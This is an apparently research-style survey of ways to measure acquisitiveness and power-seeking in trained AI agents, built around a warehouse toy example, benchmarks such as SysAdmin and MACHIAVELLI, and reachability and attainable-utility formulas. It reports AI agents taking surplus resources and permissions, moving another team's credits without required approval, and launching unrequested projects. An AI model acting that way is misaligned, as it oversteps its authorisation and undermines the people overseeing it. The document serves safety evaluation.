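# Measuring acquisitiveness in trained agents: surplus holdings, reachability, POWER and option value

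## What is being measured, and the example used to compare measures

Acquisitiveness in a trained artificial agent is a tendency to gain and keep more resources or control than its task needs, where those needs include sensible insurance against bad luck. The resources may be money, materials, computing power, accounts or permissions. An agent's *holdings* are whatever it controls at a given time. A warehouse program that buys a few spare crates in case of a large order is not acquisitive in this sense, but one that fills the building with crates nobody will order may well be. A useful measure of acquisitiveness gives the first program a low number and the second a high one.

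A long-standing worry in AI safety is that an agent trained for some harmless purpose might learn to collect money, tools or time, because these make many different goals easier to reach. This argument is called instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in it, but concludes that it may not help much in predicting what a given agent will do. The argument concerns agents in general, whereas measurement is a way to find out how acquisitive a particular agent is, once it has been trained and can be run as often as needed.

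In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) used a definition close to the one above. They put seven language models in charge of a sandboxed Linux machine and counted any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination as power-seeking if it went beyond what the assigned task needed. For each task, they fixed the minimum resources and permissions, then checked whether the model took more. For example, a model asked to create an account with read-only access to some logs does not need to give itself unrestricted control of the machine. After correcting the automated judges' verdicts against human labels, they estimated power-seeking rates of between 0 and about 5 percent per model.

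A bare minimum is an adequate baseline for creating a user account, because the requirements are known in advance. It works badly for someone who must buy stock before knowing the demand, because no single minimum applies, and ignoring the uncertainty would mean counting all spare stock as acquisitive. *Surplus* is holdings minus a stated estimate of what the task needs. The *prudent reserve* is the part of the surplus that raises expected task performance because the future is uncertain. The rest of the surplus is *excess*, which is the part that acquisitiveness refers to.

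### The warehouse

One small example is enough to compare the candidate measures. An agent runs a warehouse for a single round and buys crates at 1 coin each before it knows the demand. Demand is 8 crates with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/2, or 12 with probability 1/4, which averages 10. Each crate delivered earns 5 coins, and leftover crates earn nothing in the task.

Leftover crates do have a use outside the task. After delivery, the agent can trade them at fixed rates, where five crates buy one machine, ten buy two machines and fifteen buy a licence. It can also decline to trade. The choice is permanent, so the warehouse has four end states (nothing, one machine, two machines, licence). Any crates that remain after a trade are not counted. The task reward is zero in all four end states, so the task gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them.

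Two agents work under these rules. One always buys 12 crates and the other always buys 20.

| Demand | Probability | Left over after buying 12 | Left over after buying 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/4 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 1/4 | 0 | 8 |

Both agents fill every order, so each takes in 50 coins on average. After the cost of the crates, the first agent makes 38 coins and the second makes 30. Twelve crates is the most profitable stock. The second agent's eight extra crates cost eight coins and never sell.

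(Why bother with the tariff? Without it a leftover crate would be good for nothing whatever, and any measure based on what an agent *could* do with its holdings would have nothing to register.)

### States, actions and value

We assume that both agents learned their habits by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state must therefore include everything that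 affects what comes next, which in the warehouse is the stage of the round, the number of crates, and the demand once it has appeared.

A *policy* is the rule the agent learns in training for choosing an action in each situation. "Buy 12" and "buy 20" are the first actions under two different policies.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a coin received ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a coin today, and one coin at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10 coins. Discounting matters here because end states are permanent, so a goal that rewards owning a machine keeps rewarding it at every step. The crate business lasts only one round, and the example does not discount its coins.

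The *value* of a policy π at a state s, under a reward function R, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts at s and follows π:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big],\qquad V^{*}_R(s)=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_R(s).$$

The expression on the right is the *optimal value*, the highest value any policy achieves from that state. At the start of the round, the two warehouse policies have values of 38 and 30, and the optimal value is 38.

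Optimal value can be calculated for any reward function R, not only the task's own reward. Several of the candidate measures use this flexibility. For example, we can calculate the optimal value of a roomful of leftover crates under a reward function that gives reward only for licences. The maximum is taken over all policies, including those the agent has no hope of finding. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the person buying a ticket has the power to win. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks. A measure built on optimal value therefore describes the opportunities a state contains, which a less capable agent may be unable to take.

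Last, the do-nothing action, or *no-op*, serves as a point of comparison. In the warehouse, it means buying no crates before demand appears and making no trade afterwards.

### How much, what for, and why

People who call an agent acquisitive may be referring to how much it holds, what it could do with its holdings, or why it holds them. An agent can easily be acquisitive in one of these senses but not another.

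The first measure is the amount left over. After a demand of 10, the 20-crate agent has ten crates on the floor and the other agent has two. This count doesn't show whether ten crates are worth having.

What leftover crates make possible depends on the tariff. One to four crates buy nothing, and five to nine buy one machine. Political philosophers disagree about whether power can be reduced to resources. Peter Morriss held that this reduction is a mistake, the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that it is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally, as when the power of money depends on its distribution. Both positions lead to much the same practice here, which is to report the count of resources with the facts that determine what they make possible.

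Nor does more always mean better off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the limited sense in which it does. Suppose that the policies open to an agent with few resources, Π₁, are all still open to it with more resources, Π₂, at the same value and no extra cost. Then

$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_2}V(\pi)\;\ge\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_1}V(\pi),$$

that is, the best attainable result cannot get worse. Crates that turned up free at the door would meet the condition. Crates at a coin each do not, which is how the 20-crate agent manages to have the larger pile and the smaller profit.

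The 20-crate agent might hold that many crates for several reasons. Tarsney uses the usual distinction between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which serve something further. The agent might want crates as a means of getting machines, or it might have come to value crates for their own sake. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) illustrates how training could have the second effect, with a scenario Turner calls implausibly specific. Agents rewarded only for completing tasks might come to value gaining resources for its own sake, because doing so had improved their task performance during training. The 20-crate agent might also be wrong about how many crates it needs, because it trained in a warehouse where customers sometimes ordered 20.

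All of these agents buy the same 20 crates, so a measure based only on the purchase can't tell them apart. The definition of acquisitiveness doesn't require it to, since it concerns what the agent tends to do. But the motive helps predict how each agent would respond to a change. If the tariff changed so that crates could no longer be used to get anything, the agent that wanted machines would have no reason to overbuy, while the agent that values crates would continue. Better data on demand would correct only the mistaken agent's overbuying.

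Human categories of motive may not carry over to machines. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote one scoring rubric for power as a value, which treats status and control over people or resources as desirable ends, and another for the need for power, a drive to seek personal impact or control. They separated the two because psychologists do so for humans, and they leave open whether the distinction holds for artificial agents.

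### From a measure of states to a score for an agent

Most of the candidate quantities measure *states*. They assign a number to a situation, such as "delivery is over and 12 crates are left", based on how much the agent has or controls there. The number is the same whether the agent planned to get the crates or found them by chance, so we can learn little about the agent from it.

The same gap separates capabilities from propensities, which Romero and Li's group describe as what a system can do and what it tends to do. Even very competent agents don't always head for the states with the most control. Turner and Smith's group showed this with a small example using POWER, their formal measure of the average ability to achieve goals. One move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When they drew reward functions at random, the first move was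 optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. Whether an agent steers towards control therefore has to be measured separately from its competence.

Looking means following the agent through its run. Let m be any state measure, π the agent's policy, and π₀ a comparison policy, the *baseline*. Choose weights w that add up to one over the steps of a run. The agent's score is then

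$$\text{score}_m(\pi)=\sum_t w_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[m(s_t)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[m(s_t)]\Big).$$

In practice, one runs the agent many times, records the states it passes through, computes m for each and takes the average, then does the same for the baseline and subtracts. If the weights in the average shrink by a factor γ at each step, the agent's average is, up to a constant, the value of its policy when m is the reward. The score then measures how well the agent would do, compared with the baseline, if it were rewarded for control.

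The simplest weighting for the warehouse puts all the weight on the moment between delivery and the trade. If m(k) is the value of the measure with k crates left, then before any subtraction the 12-crate agent gets ¼m(4) + ½m(2) + ¼m(0), and the 20-crate agent gets ¼m(12) + ½m(10) + ¼m(8). Most of the candidates differ only in the function used for m.

The baseline should be chosen as carefully as the measure, and *Conservative Agency* discusses three options. Comparison with the *starting state* counts every later change against the agent, including changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparison with *inaction*, the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, removes that fault but can create odd incentives. A robot rewarded for rescuing a discarded vase might rescue it, collect the reward, and then throw it away to avoid the penalty for departing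 from the inaction outcome. This is mainly a danger when the score is used in training, and less so when it is only used to assess a finished agent. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli prefer *stepwise inaction*, which at each step compares the agent's action with doing nothing from that point. Each action then counts only once, and doing nothing adds no penalty.

That last property is useful for avoiding side effects but a problem for measuring acquisitiveness, which includes keeping things as well as gaining them. An agent that bought a thousand crates last year and has only held them since would score zero at every step this year.

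The three baselines also ignore what the task needs. Compared with doing nothing, the 12-crate agent has a small surplus and so appears slightly acquisitive. For acquisitiveness in the sense defined above, the more natural baseline is a policy that does the task as well as possible. The 12-crate agent then scores exactly zero on every measure, because it is being compared with itself. Using this baseline requires knowing or estimating what the best policy would do, which is easy in a warehouse with three levels of demand but hard in most places where anyone would want to use the score.

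With that baseline, scores can also fall below zero, and a low score is not necessarily good. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that too little of a tendency can hurt performance as much as too much. It models the chance of success on a task as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling, with an "ideal band" between them. Its example is risk aversion, where both too little and too much lead to bad choices among gambles. In the warehouse, an agent that bought too little, only 8 crates, would earn 32 coins, close to the hoarder's 30, so low profit alone can't be the measure of acquisitiveness.

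### What each measure should reveal about the two agents

The count of surplus crates is the easiest measure to compute. It should show how far each stock exceeds the stated need, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of that need. Reachability measures which of the four end states each agent can still get to from its leftovers, and how reliably. Attainable utility measures how well each agent would do if it were given a different goal, such as owning two machines.

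POWER averages over a distribution of such goals. For the two agents, it should show how much the larger pile would help with a goal picked at random. Empowerment leaves goals out and measures, in bits, how much the choice of trade influences the warehouse's final state. All of these measures depend on what the agent could do next with its leftovers, and one would expect none of them to rank the 12-crate agent above the other. The size of the difference is less predictable, as is how the measures would score a reserve that the task justifies but that also opens up options.

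The counterfactual value of holdings is the change in expected profit when some crates are removed before demand appears and everything else stays the same. If two crates are removed, the 12-crate agent will sometimes run short, while the 20-crate agent can still serve every customer. Of the candidate measures, this one is tied most directly to the task's own reward, so it is the natural one to use when trying to distinguish a prudent reserve from excess.

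## Counting resources held beyond what the task needs

The most direct way to score acquisitiveness is to compute the surplus. A tester lists the resources the agent could gain, puts them in one unit, estimates how much of each the task needs, subtracts, and decides at which point in the run to take the reading. Let h_i(t) be the amount of resource i that the agent holds at time t, n_i(t) the amount the task needs at that time, and p_i the worth of one unit. The surplus is then

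$$S(t)=\sum_i p_i\,\big(h_i(t)-n_i(t)\big).$$

At first, crates are the only resource to count in the warehouse. Expected demand is 10 crates, so the agent that buys 12 has a surplus of 2 and the agent that buys 20 has a surplus of 10. An agent that bought 8 would have a surplus of −2.

When there is more than one resource, a shortage of one can cancel a surplus of another. An agent that has ten coins' worth of excess crates but is ten coins short of its driver's fee would score zero, even though the driver won't accept crates as payment. Replacing each difference h_i − n_i with max(0, h_i − n_i) prevents this, but the score then ignores shortages, so the tester has to report them separately.

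### Estimating the need

Most of the difficulty is in determining n, the minimum the task needs. The test's designer can write down a minimum in advance. Some recent work on *least privilege*, the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires, shows how to check such a minimum. *SkillScope* (2026) calls an agent's action unnecessary if the requested task would be just as complete without it. The test set in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) offers agents a choice between weaker and stronger tools. Human reviewers discarded every case in which the weaker tools couldn't finish the job, since picking a stronger one might then be rational.

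Both checks test whether the task got done on one occasion, so, like any bare minimum, they make no allowance for uncertain demand. On a day when customers order 8 crates, the agent with 12 crates could lose four and still fill the orders, so all four count as surplus.

A second option is to run many agents, or one agent many times, and take the smallest holdings that were enough to complete the task. This requires no theory of the task, but a lucky run can make the estimate too low. An agent that buys 8 crates fills every order on one day in four, so with enough runs the leanest success will be an 8-crate run on a quiet day. Requiring the same stock to succeed across a large batch of days would raise the estimate to 12 crates.

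The third option is to compute the policy that does best on the task reward alone, and use its holdings as the measure of need. For a single purchase before an uncertain demand, this is the textbook newsvendor problem. The best order is the smallest quantity q for which the probability that demand is at most q reaches the *critical ratio*, which is (price − cost)/price when leftovers are worthless. In the warehouse the ratio is (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. Demand is at most 10 with probability 0.75, which is below 0.8, and at most 12 with probability 1, so the best order is 12. This already includes a sensible buffer against high demand, so anything held beyond 12 is excess.

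| Estimate of need | Crates needed | Surplus after buying 12 | Surplus after buying 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanest successful run, with luck | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Expected demand | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Solver for the task reward | 12 | 0 | 8 |

The gap between the two agents is eight crates in every row because the estimate of need cancels out. Even a poor estimate is therefore enough to tell which of two agents holds more for the same task. A good estimate matters when deciding whether either agent is acquisitive at all.

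Outside small examples, a "solver" is often just a decent rule of thumb. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days and compared them with a rule-based program built on the newsvendor ratio. The program finished with net assets of about 211,000 yuan. Four of the five models did worse, but GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 309,000. It kept 89 percent of its shelf space stocked on average, against 65 percent for the program. If the program's holdings define the need, GPT-6.1 Sol was overstocked. But fuller machines attract more customers in this simulator, so some of the extra stock was probably worth holding.

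Comparing holdings with an exact optimum can still mislead if the tester tries only one setting. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) compares the orders of some older language models with the optimal order. In one low-margin case, the best order was 75 units and GPT-4 ordered 175 on average, a surplus of 100 that looks like hoarding. In the matching high-margin case, the best order was 225 and GPT-4 ordered 182. Because it ordered nearly the same amount both times, the surplus probably reflects a weak response to the margin rather than a tendency to hoard. Human subjects also ordered too much in the low-margin case and too little in the high-margin case. A tester can easily catch this by varying the need and checking whether the surplus keeps its sign.

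Whether agents' requests count as a surplus also depends on how much weight the solver gives to later rounds. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a language model share an energy reserve that partly refilled each round, with each copy instructed to keep its own electricity running. In the scarcest condition, demand was 1.2 times the fastest rate at which the reserve could refill. The agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate across three model families, and the reserve ran down. Measured against each night's demand, the agents took roughly what they needed. They took too much compared with the plan of a solver with a discount factor of 0.95, which sustained the reserve even when each simulated user looked after only itself.

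### Choosing when to measure

Peak holdings are a suitable measure for resources that are dangerous to have even briefly, such as administrator rights, while final holdings suit resources that last. An average over the run is less sensitive to a single unusual moment, but it still depends on how often deliveries arrive.

In the warehouse, the two agents have surpluses of 2 and 10 crates over expected demand, measured before demand appears. After delivery the task needs no crates, so every leftover is surplus, and the leftovers also average 2 and 10. The two measurements agree because both agents fill every order. They would differ for an agent that buys 8 crates, whose surplus would be −2 before demand appears and 0 afterwards.

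Measuring after the trade is more likely to mislead. By then the 20-crate agent may have turned its leftover crates into two machines (on three days out of four) or one (on the fourth), and a tester who counts only crates finds none in either warehouse. The list of resources therefore has to include anything the first resource can be turned into.

Final holdings also don't distinguish what an agent sought from what it happened to receive. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a Nepalese lakeside town with 100 language-model agents and logged every balance. They gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. After 311 simulated hours, those agents still held 96.7 percent of the money, whereas people typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall. This doesn't suggest that the agents wanted to be rich, only that they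 left most of the money unspent. The length of the run also mattered. The rank correlation between agents' starting and final wealth was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, but 0.752 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks. Since acquisitiveness covers both gaining and keeping, a log should separate what the agent started with, what others gave it, what it obtained by its own actions, and what it let go.

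### Putting unlike goods in one unit

Crates, machines and coins can be added into one total only if each has a price. The obvious choice is the purchase price. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an earlier vending-machine simulation, values unsold stock at its wholesale purchase price.

Economists might prefer marginal values, meaning what one more unit of each good would add to expected reward. The ratio of two marginal values gives an exchange rate, so if one more hour of computing time helps the task as much as three more coins, the hour counts as three coins. This works well for goods that are still scarce but fails for surplus goods, which are the ones being measured here. The thirteenth crate adds nothing to the warehouse's sales, so its marginal value to the task is zero, and so is the value of the whole excess. A simulated society in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM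 Agent Societies* (2026) is an extreme case. An agent's utility each round depends only on the good it is shortest of, relative to its preferences, so more of any other good would add nothing that round.

The value assigned to surplus resources must therefore come from outside the task. It could be their purchase cost or what they could buy elsewhere. The second can't be a fixed value per crate, because under the warehouse tariff crates buy nothing until there are five, which buy a machine.

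Permissions are even harder to count, because they seldom have a market price and using one doesn't use it up. Their worth also depends on which others the holder has. Permission to read customer records and permission to send data outside the organization may each be harmless alone but harmful together, and administrator rights let the holder grant itself most other rights. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* avoids prices by sorting tools into five levels of risk. These levels can be ranked but not sensibly added, because nobody has shown that two level-2 tools equal one level-4 tool. Microsoft did offer a single number for unused or excessive permissions, the Permission Creep Index, as part of a larger product. In *Important change announcement*, Dadzie (2025) set out that product's November 2025 retirement.

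For permissions, it is usually better to subtract sets than counts. The tester lists the permissions the agent holds, removes those the task requires, and reports the rest by name. If either of two sets would suffice for the task, the tester should subtract the one that leaves the smaller surplus.

The remaining surplus may still not be the agent's doing, since administrators grant permissions generously and rarely take them back. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud systems used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another study that found 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub over-privileged. Agents' own choices are better evidence. The same paper reports that 6 of 11 language-model agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases when a weaker one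 would have been enough. It also notes that the authority a task requires can change partway through as new subgoals arise, so n must be indexed by time for permissions as well as for crates.

### The SysAdmin benchmark

The SysAdmin benchmark by Azarm and colleagues aims to quantify the gap between what an agent acquires and what it needed, using a minimum set by the designer. Each run puts a model through ten system-administration tasks in one continuous conversation. Seven models did ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The conditions varied whether the model was threatened with termination if its test pass rate ended below 70 percent, and whether it was told that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

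The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. The SysAdmin rates may not hold for newer models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Shi and colleagues tested in October 2026.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the logs and scored them on five dimensions: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. Resource acquisition, which includes hoarding and needless data collection, is the closest to surplus holdings. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.037 for GPT-5 mini, 0.008 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 0.005 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.001 for Grok 4, and zero for Grok 4 Fast. Because the scores average a judge's ratings, a model that took one spare gigabyte of storage could score the same as a model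 that took a thousand. The benchmark therefore measures how often and how blatantly models exceed the minimum more than how far they exceed it.

To find out how far to trust the judge, two human annotators read all 51 tasks that it had flagged as power-seeking and a random sample of 51 that it had not. They rejected 11 of the flags and found nothing that the judge had missed. The correction then uses two properties of the judge. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of benign cases that it leaves alone. If p is the rate at which the judge raises flags, the estimated true rate is

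$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

There are no known misses, so q₁ is 1 and the formula only removes false alarms. Across all tasks, the number of flags falls from 51 in 2,800 (1.8 percent) to 40 (1.4 percent). The corrected rates by model were 0 for Grok 4 Fast, 0.28 percent for GPT-5 mini, 0.78 percent for both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.03 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.54 percent for GPT-5.2 and 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correction uses the same q₀ for every model, so it takes a little under half a percentage point off each nonzero rate, regardless of which models set off the false alarms.

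The weak point is q₁. Azarm and colleagues checked further unflagged tasks, again found no real cases, and then assumed that all 2,749 were benign. They list this assumption among their limitations. If the judge had missed real cases in 5.7 percent of the unflagged tasks, a random sample of 51 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. There would then be about 157 missed cases, and the overall rate would be near 7 percent instead of 1.4. The further checks lower the plausible number of missed cases, but they can't show that it is zero.

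In a positive control of 40 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was explicitly told to acquire privileges, expand its role and persist after termination signals. The judge flagged every run, and human evaluators agreed. So the judge can detect flagrant power-seeking, at least by a copy of itself, but the control doesn't show that it would detect one inconspicuous extra account on an otherwise tidy machine. Azarm and colleagues had also tuned the judge not to flag unneeded use of administrator commands where that is standard practice, although some of that use is surplus permission in this section's sense.

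Some of the flagged behaviour came from confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of the tasks still in its queue, and after finishing one it would sometimes start another without being told to, guessing the instructions from the name. In one run it finished a log summary, then invented a data-processing project and installed two programs for it. The judge scored this as environment modification, the dimension in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far its highest average (0.075). On resource acquisition, it scored below four of the other six models. GPT-5 mini had the highest resource-acquisition score but the second-lowest corrected rate overall. The resource-acquisition score is therefore a better guide to holdings than the overall rate.

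### Reading the environment instead of asking a judge

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) removes most of the judging from scoring. Each of its seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut, and a program checks the final state of the files and accounts for signs that the agent used the shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is about to run out, and the agent can move credits from another team without the approval the rules require. After two manual adjustments, 86 of the 1,680 samples from ten models (5.1 percent) showed the shortcut behaviour.

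In two of their variations, the rules allow the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one. Agents took it in about 8 percent of samples when it was useful and in about 0.5 percent (one case in 210) when it was useless. Taking a permitted shortcut that serves no purpose is close to taking pure surplus.

When the experimenters blocked the official route, the rate rose from 4 cases in 210 to 37. One of those cases shows a limit of counting surplus. The model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred 500 credits from another team. Its surplus is zero because it took only what the task needed, even though the credits weren't its to take. A surplus formula measures whether an agent holds too much, so it doesn't show whether the agent was entitled to what it took.

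### MACHIAVELLI, an earlier attempt

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores an agent's gains in power using annotated stories. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which annotators labelled the choices. Power is defined as the ability to influence the state of the world and has four components: physical energy in watts, money, effects on characters' well-being, and social influence. An agent's power is the sum of all four over every scene of a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs. Results are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

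In ten of the games, Mujtaba and colleagues found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise game points scored 164 for power overall and 151 for money. It also earned about two and a half times as many game points as the random agent. A version penalised for harmful choices during training scored 106 for power and still earned most of the game points.

The annotations make it possible to score power in stories where nobody could write down a state space, but they don't subtract the power that the task needs. A random player's power is a poor estimate of that need, since it mostly fails at the games. Some of the 64 points of extra power may be necessary for winning, because a game about inheriting a kingdom is hard to win without becoming influential. It would be better to compare the agent with the least powerful playthrough that reached the same game score. The sum also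 gives equal weight to watts, money and social standing, which nobody has justified.

### When wealth is the task

Business simulations record holdings in more detail than any safety benchmark. Vending-Bench gives an agent 500 dollars and a vending machine, charges it 2 dollars a day, and tracks its cash, stock and sales. The main score is final net worth. Its successor no longer counts stock and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, reports only the money in the account after a simulated year. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) ran 18 models as online sellers and divided each one's year-end assets by its starting stake.

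If an agent's task is to end up as rich as possible, no balance exceeds what the task needs. The amount needed is limited only by what the simulated world can yield, and every agent falls short of it. *CEO-Bench* (2026) loosely estimates the most cash anyone could make in its simulated company at 2.2 billion dollars, while a simple heuristic that beat every model made 15.76 million. In *RetailBench* (2026), a reference policy with privileged knowledge of the shop finished with a net worth of about 131,500, against 24,400 for the best language model. A high balance in such a simulation is evidence of competence at the assigned job, but it can't distinguish an agent that likes money from one that follows instructions.

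Backlund and Petersson justify measuring net worth on safety grounds, because many hypothetical dangerous scenarios require an AI to acquire capital. Net worth therefore measures an agent's capability to acquire capital rather than its propensity to do so.

"Beyond need" still applies to the goods an agent buys along the way. In the Vending-Bench run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet piled up products in storage because it ordered new stock instead of refilling the machine from what it had. Backlund and Petersson call this a degree of mismanagement. Shi and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, including products with no recorded sales in that period. It ordered 80 more units of one of these when it already had 2,158 unexpired units in the warehouse.

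Net worth tends to obscure surplus stock, because both simulations value unsold items at their purchase price. If leftovers are valued at one coin each and added to average profit, both warehouse agents are worth exactly 40 coins (38 in profit plus 2 in stock for one, 30 plus 10 for the other). In AutoVend, storage fees and expiry dates eventually lower the net worth of an agent that overbuys, but stock bought shortly before the end avoids most of this loss.

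A tester with access to the logs can still compute surplus stock by comparing each product's inventory with the sales it could plausibly make before it expires or the run ends. A cap in the instructions makes this easier. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a real vending machine in an office. Its prompt, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, contained an instruction to make a profit, but also a storage capacity of about 30 of each product and a warning against much larger orders. Measuring surplus money would require a different assignment. If an agent is told to earn 500 coins and then keep the shop running, any coins it collects beyond those 500 and the shop's running costs are surplus, which the tester can count from the log.

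## Measuring reachable states and attainable utility

Reachability and attainable utility score a situation by what the agent could do from there. Both measures come from research on *side effects*, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to forbid it. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase that stands on the shortest path. The researchers wanted a number that rises when an agent ruins something, so testers need to alter the formulas somewhat to measure acquisitiveness, which should rise when an agent gains something.

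### Reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor that applies only to reachability. A state that is certainly one step away has a reachability of γ_r. A state that no policy ever gets to has a reachability of zero. The definition amounts to the optimal value of x when the only reward is 1 for arriving at y, so one can compute it backwards from the destination:

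$$R(y;y)=1,\qquad R(x;y)=\gamma_r\max_a\sum_z p(z\mid x,a)\,R(z;y)\quad\text{for }x\neq y.$$

Suppose γ_r = 0.9 and the destination is the end state with two machines. An agent with ten crates left after delivery is one trade away, so the reachability is 0.9. One step earlier, the agent has 20 crates and doesn't yet know the demand. It will have at least ten crates left with probability 3/4, and only eight with probability 1/4. The reachability is therefore 0.9 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0), or about 0.61. This number depends on both how likely the agent is to get there and how soon. At γ_r = 1, speed no longer matters, and reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever arriving, which here is 0.75.

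An obvious way to score damage is to take some baseline state and compute how hard it would be to get back to it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *unreachability*, one minus the reachability of the baseline state. Its flaw is that any irreversible act brings it to its maximum of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at every state y in the set of states S and averaging the reachability lost between the baseline state s′ and the current state s:

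$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

Their example is a world with only two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable when both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable, an undiscounted loss of 1/2, and breaking both leaves one, a loss of 3/4.

### Attainable utility

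Attainable utility replaces destinations with goals. The tester picks a set of *auxiliary goals*, reward functions R₁ to Rₙ that need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, the *action value* Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent would collect by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for that goal. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues define the penalty for an action as the summed change in these values compared with the no-op, written ∅:

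$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The training reward is the task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty, where λ is a constant and the scaled penalty is the penalty divided by the total of the no-op values. Dividing makes the result independent of the units in which the goals' rewards are measured.

Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 0.3 per step for ending with nothing, 0.6 for one machine, 0.2 for two machines and 0.9 for the licence. At γ = 0.9, an end state that gives a reward of r per step from the next step onwards is worth 9r. After a demand of 10, the agent with two crates can only end with nothing, worth 2.7, while the agent with ten crates would stop at one machine, worth 5.4, so the larger pile doubles the attainable value. If the reward for ending with nothing had been 0.8, the extra crates would have added no value.

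The division fails when the denominator is zero. For example, a goal that gives reward only for two machines has zero value for the agent with two crates. Turner and colleagues avoided this by using rewards that are positive almost everywhere. A tester with hand-picked goals should instead divide by a fixed amount, such as the value of the best end state.

Krakovna and colleagues place both measures in one family, the *value-difference measures*:

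$$d(s;s')=\sum_x w_x\,f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big).$$

Here x runs over sources of value, V_x is how much value from x a state offers, w_x is a weight, and f determines which changes count. Relative reachability has one source of value for each state, and f keeps only losses. Attainable utility has one for each auxiliary goal, and f takes the absolute change. If each goal gives a reward of 1 for a single visit to one particular state, the two kinds of value are equal and the measures differ only in f.

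### From damage to accumulation

After a demand for 10 crates, the 12-crate agent has two left and the 20-crate agent has ten. The undiscounted reachability of the four end states is as follows.

| End state | With 2 crates | With 10 crates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| One machine | 0 | 1 |
| Two machines | 0 | 1 |
| Licence | 0 | 0 |

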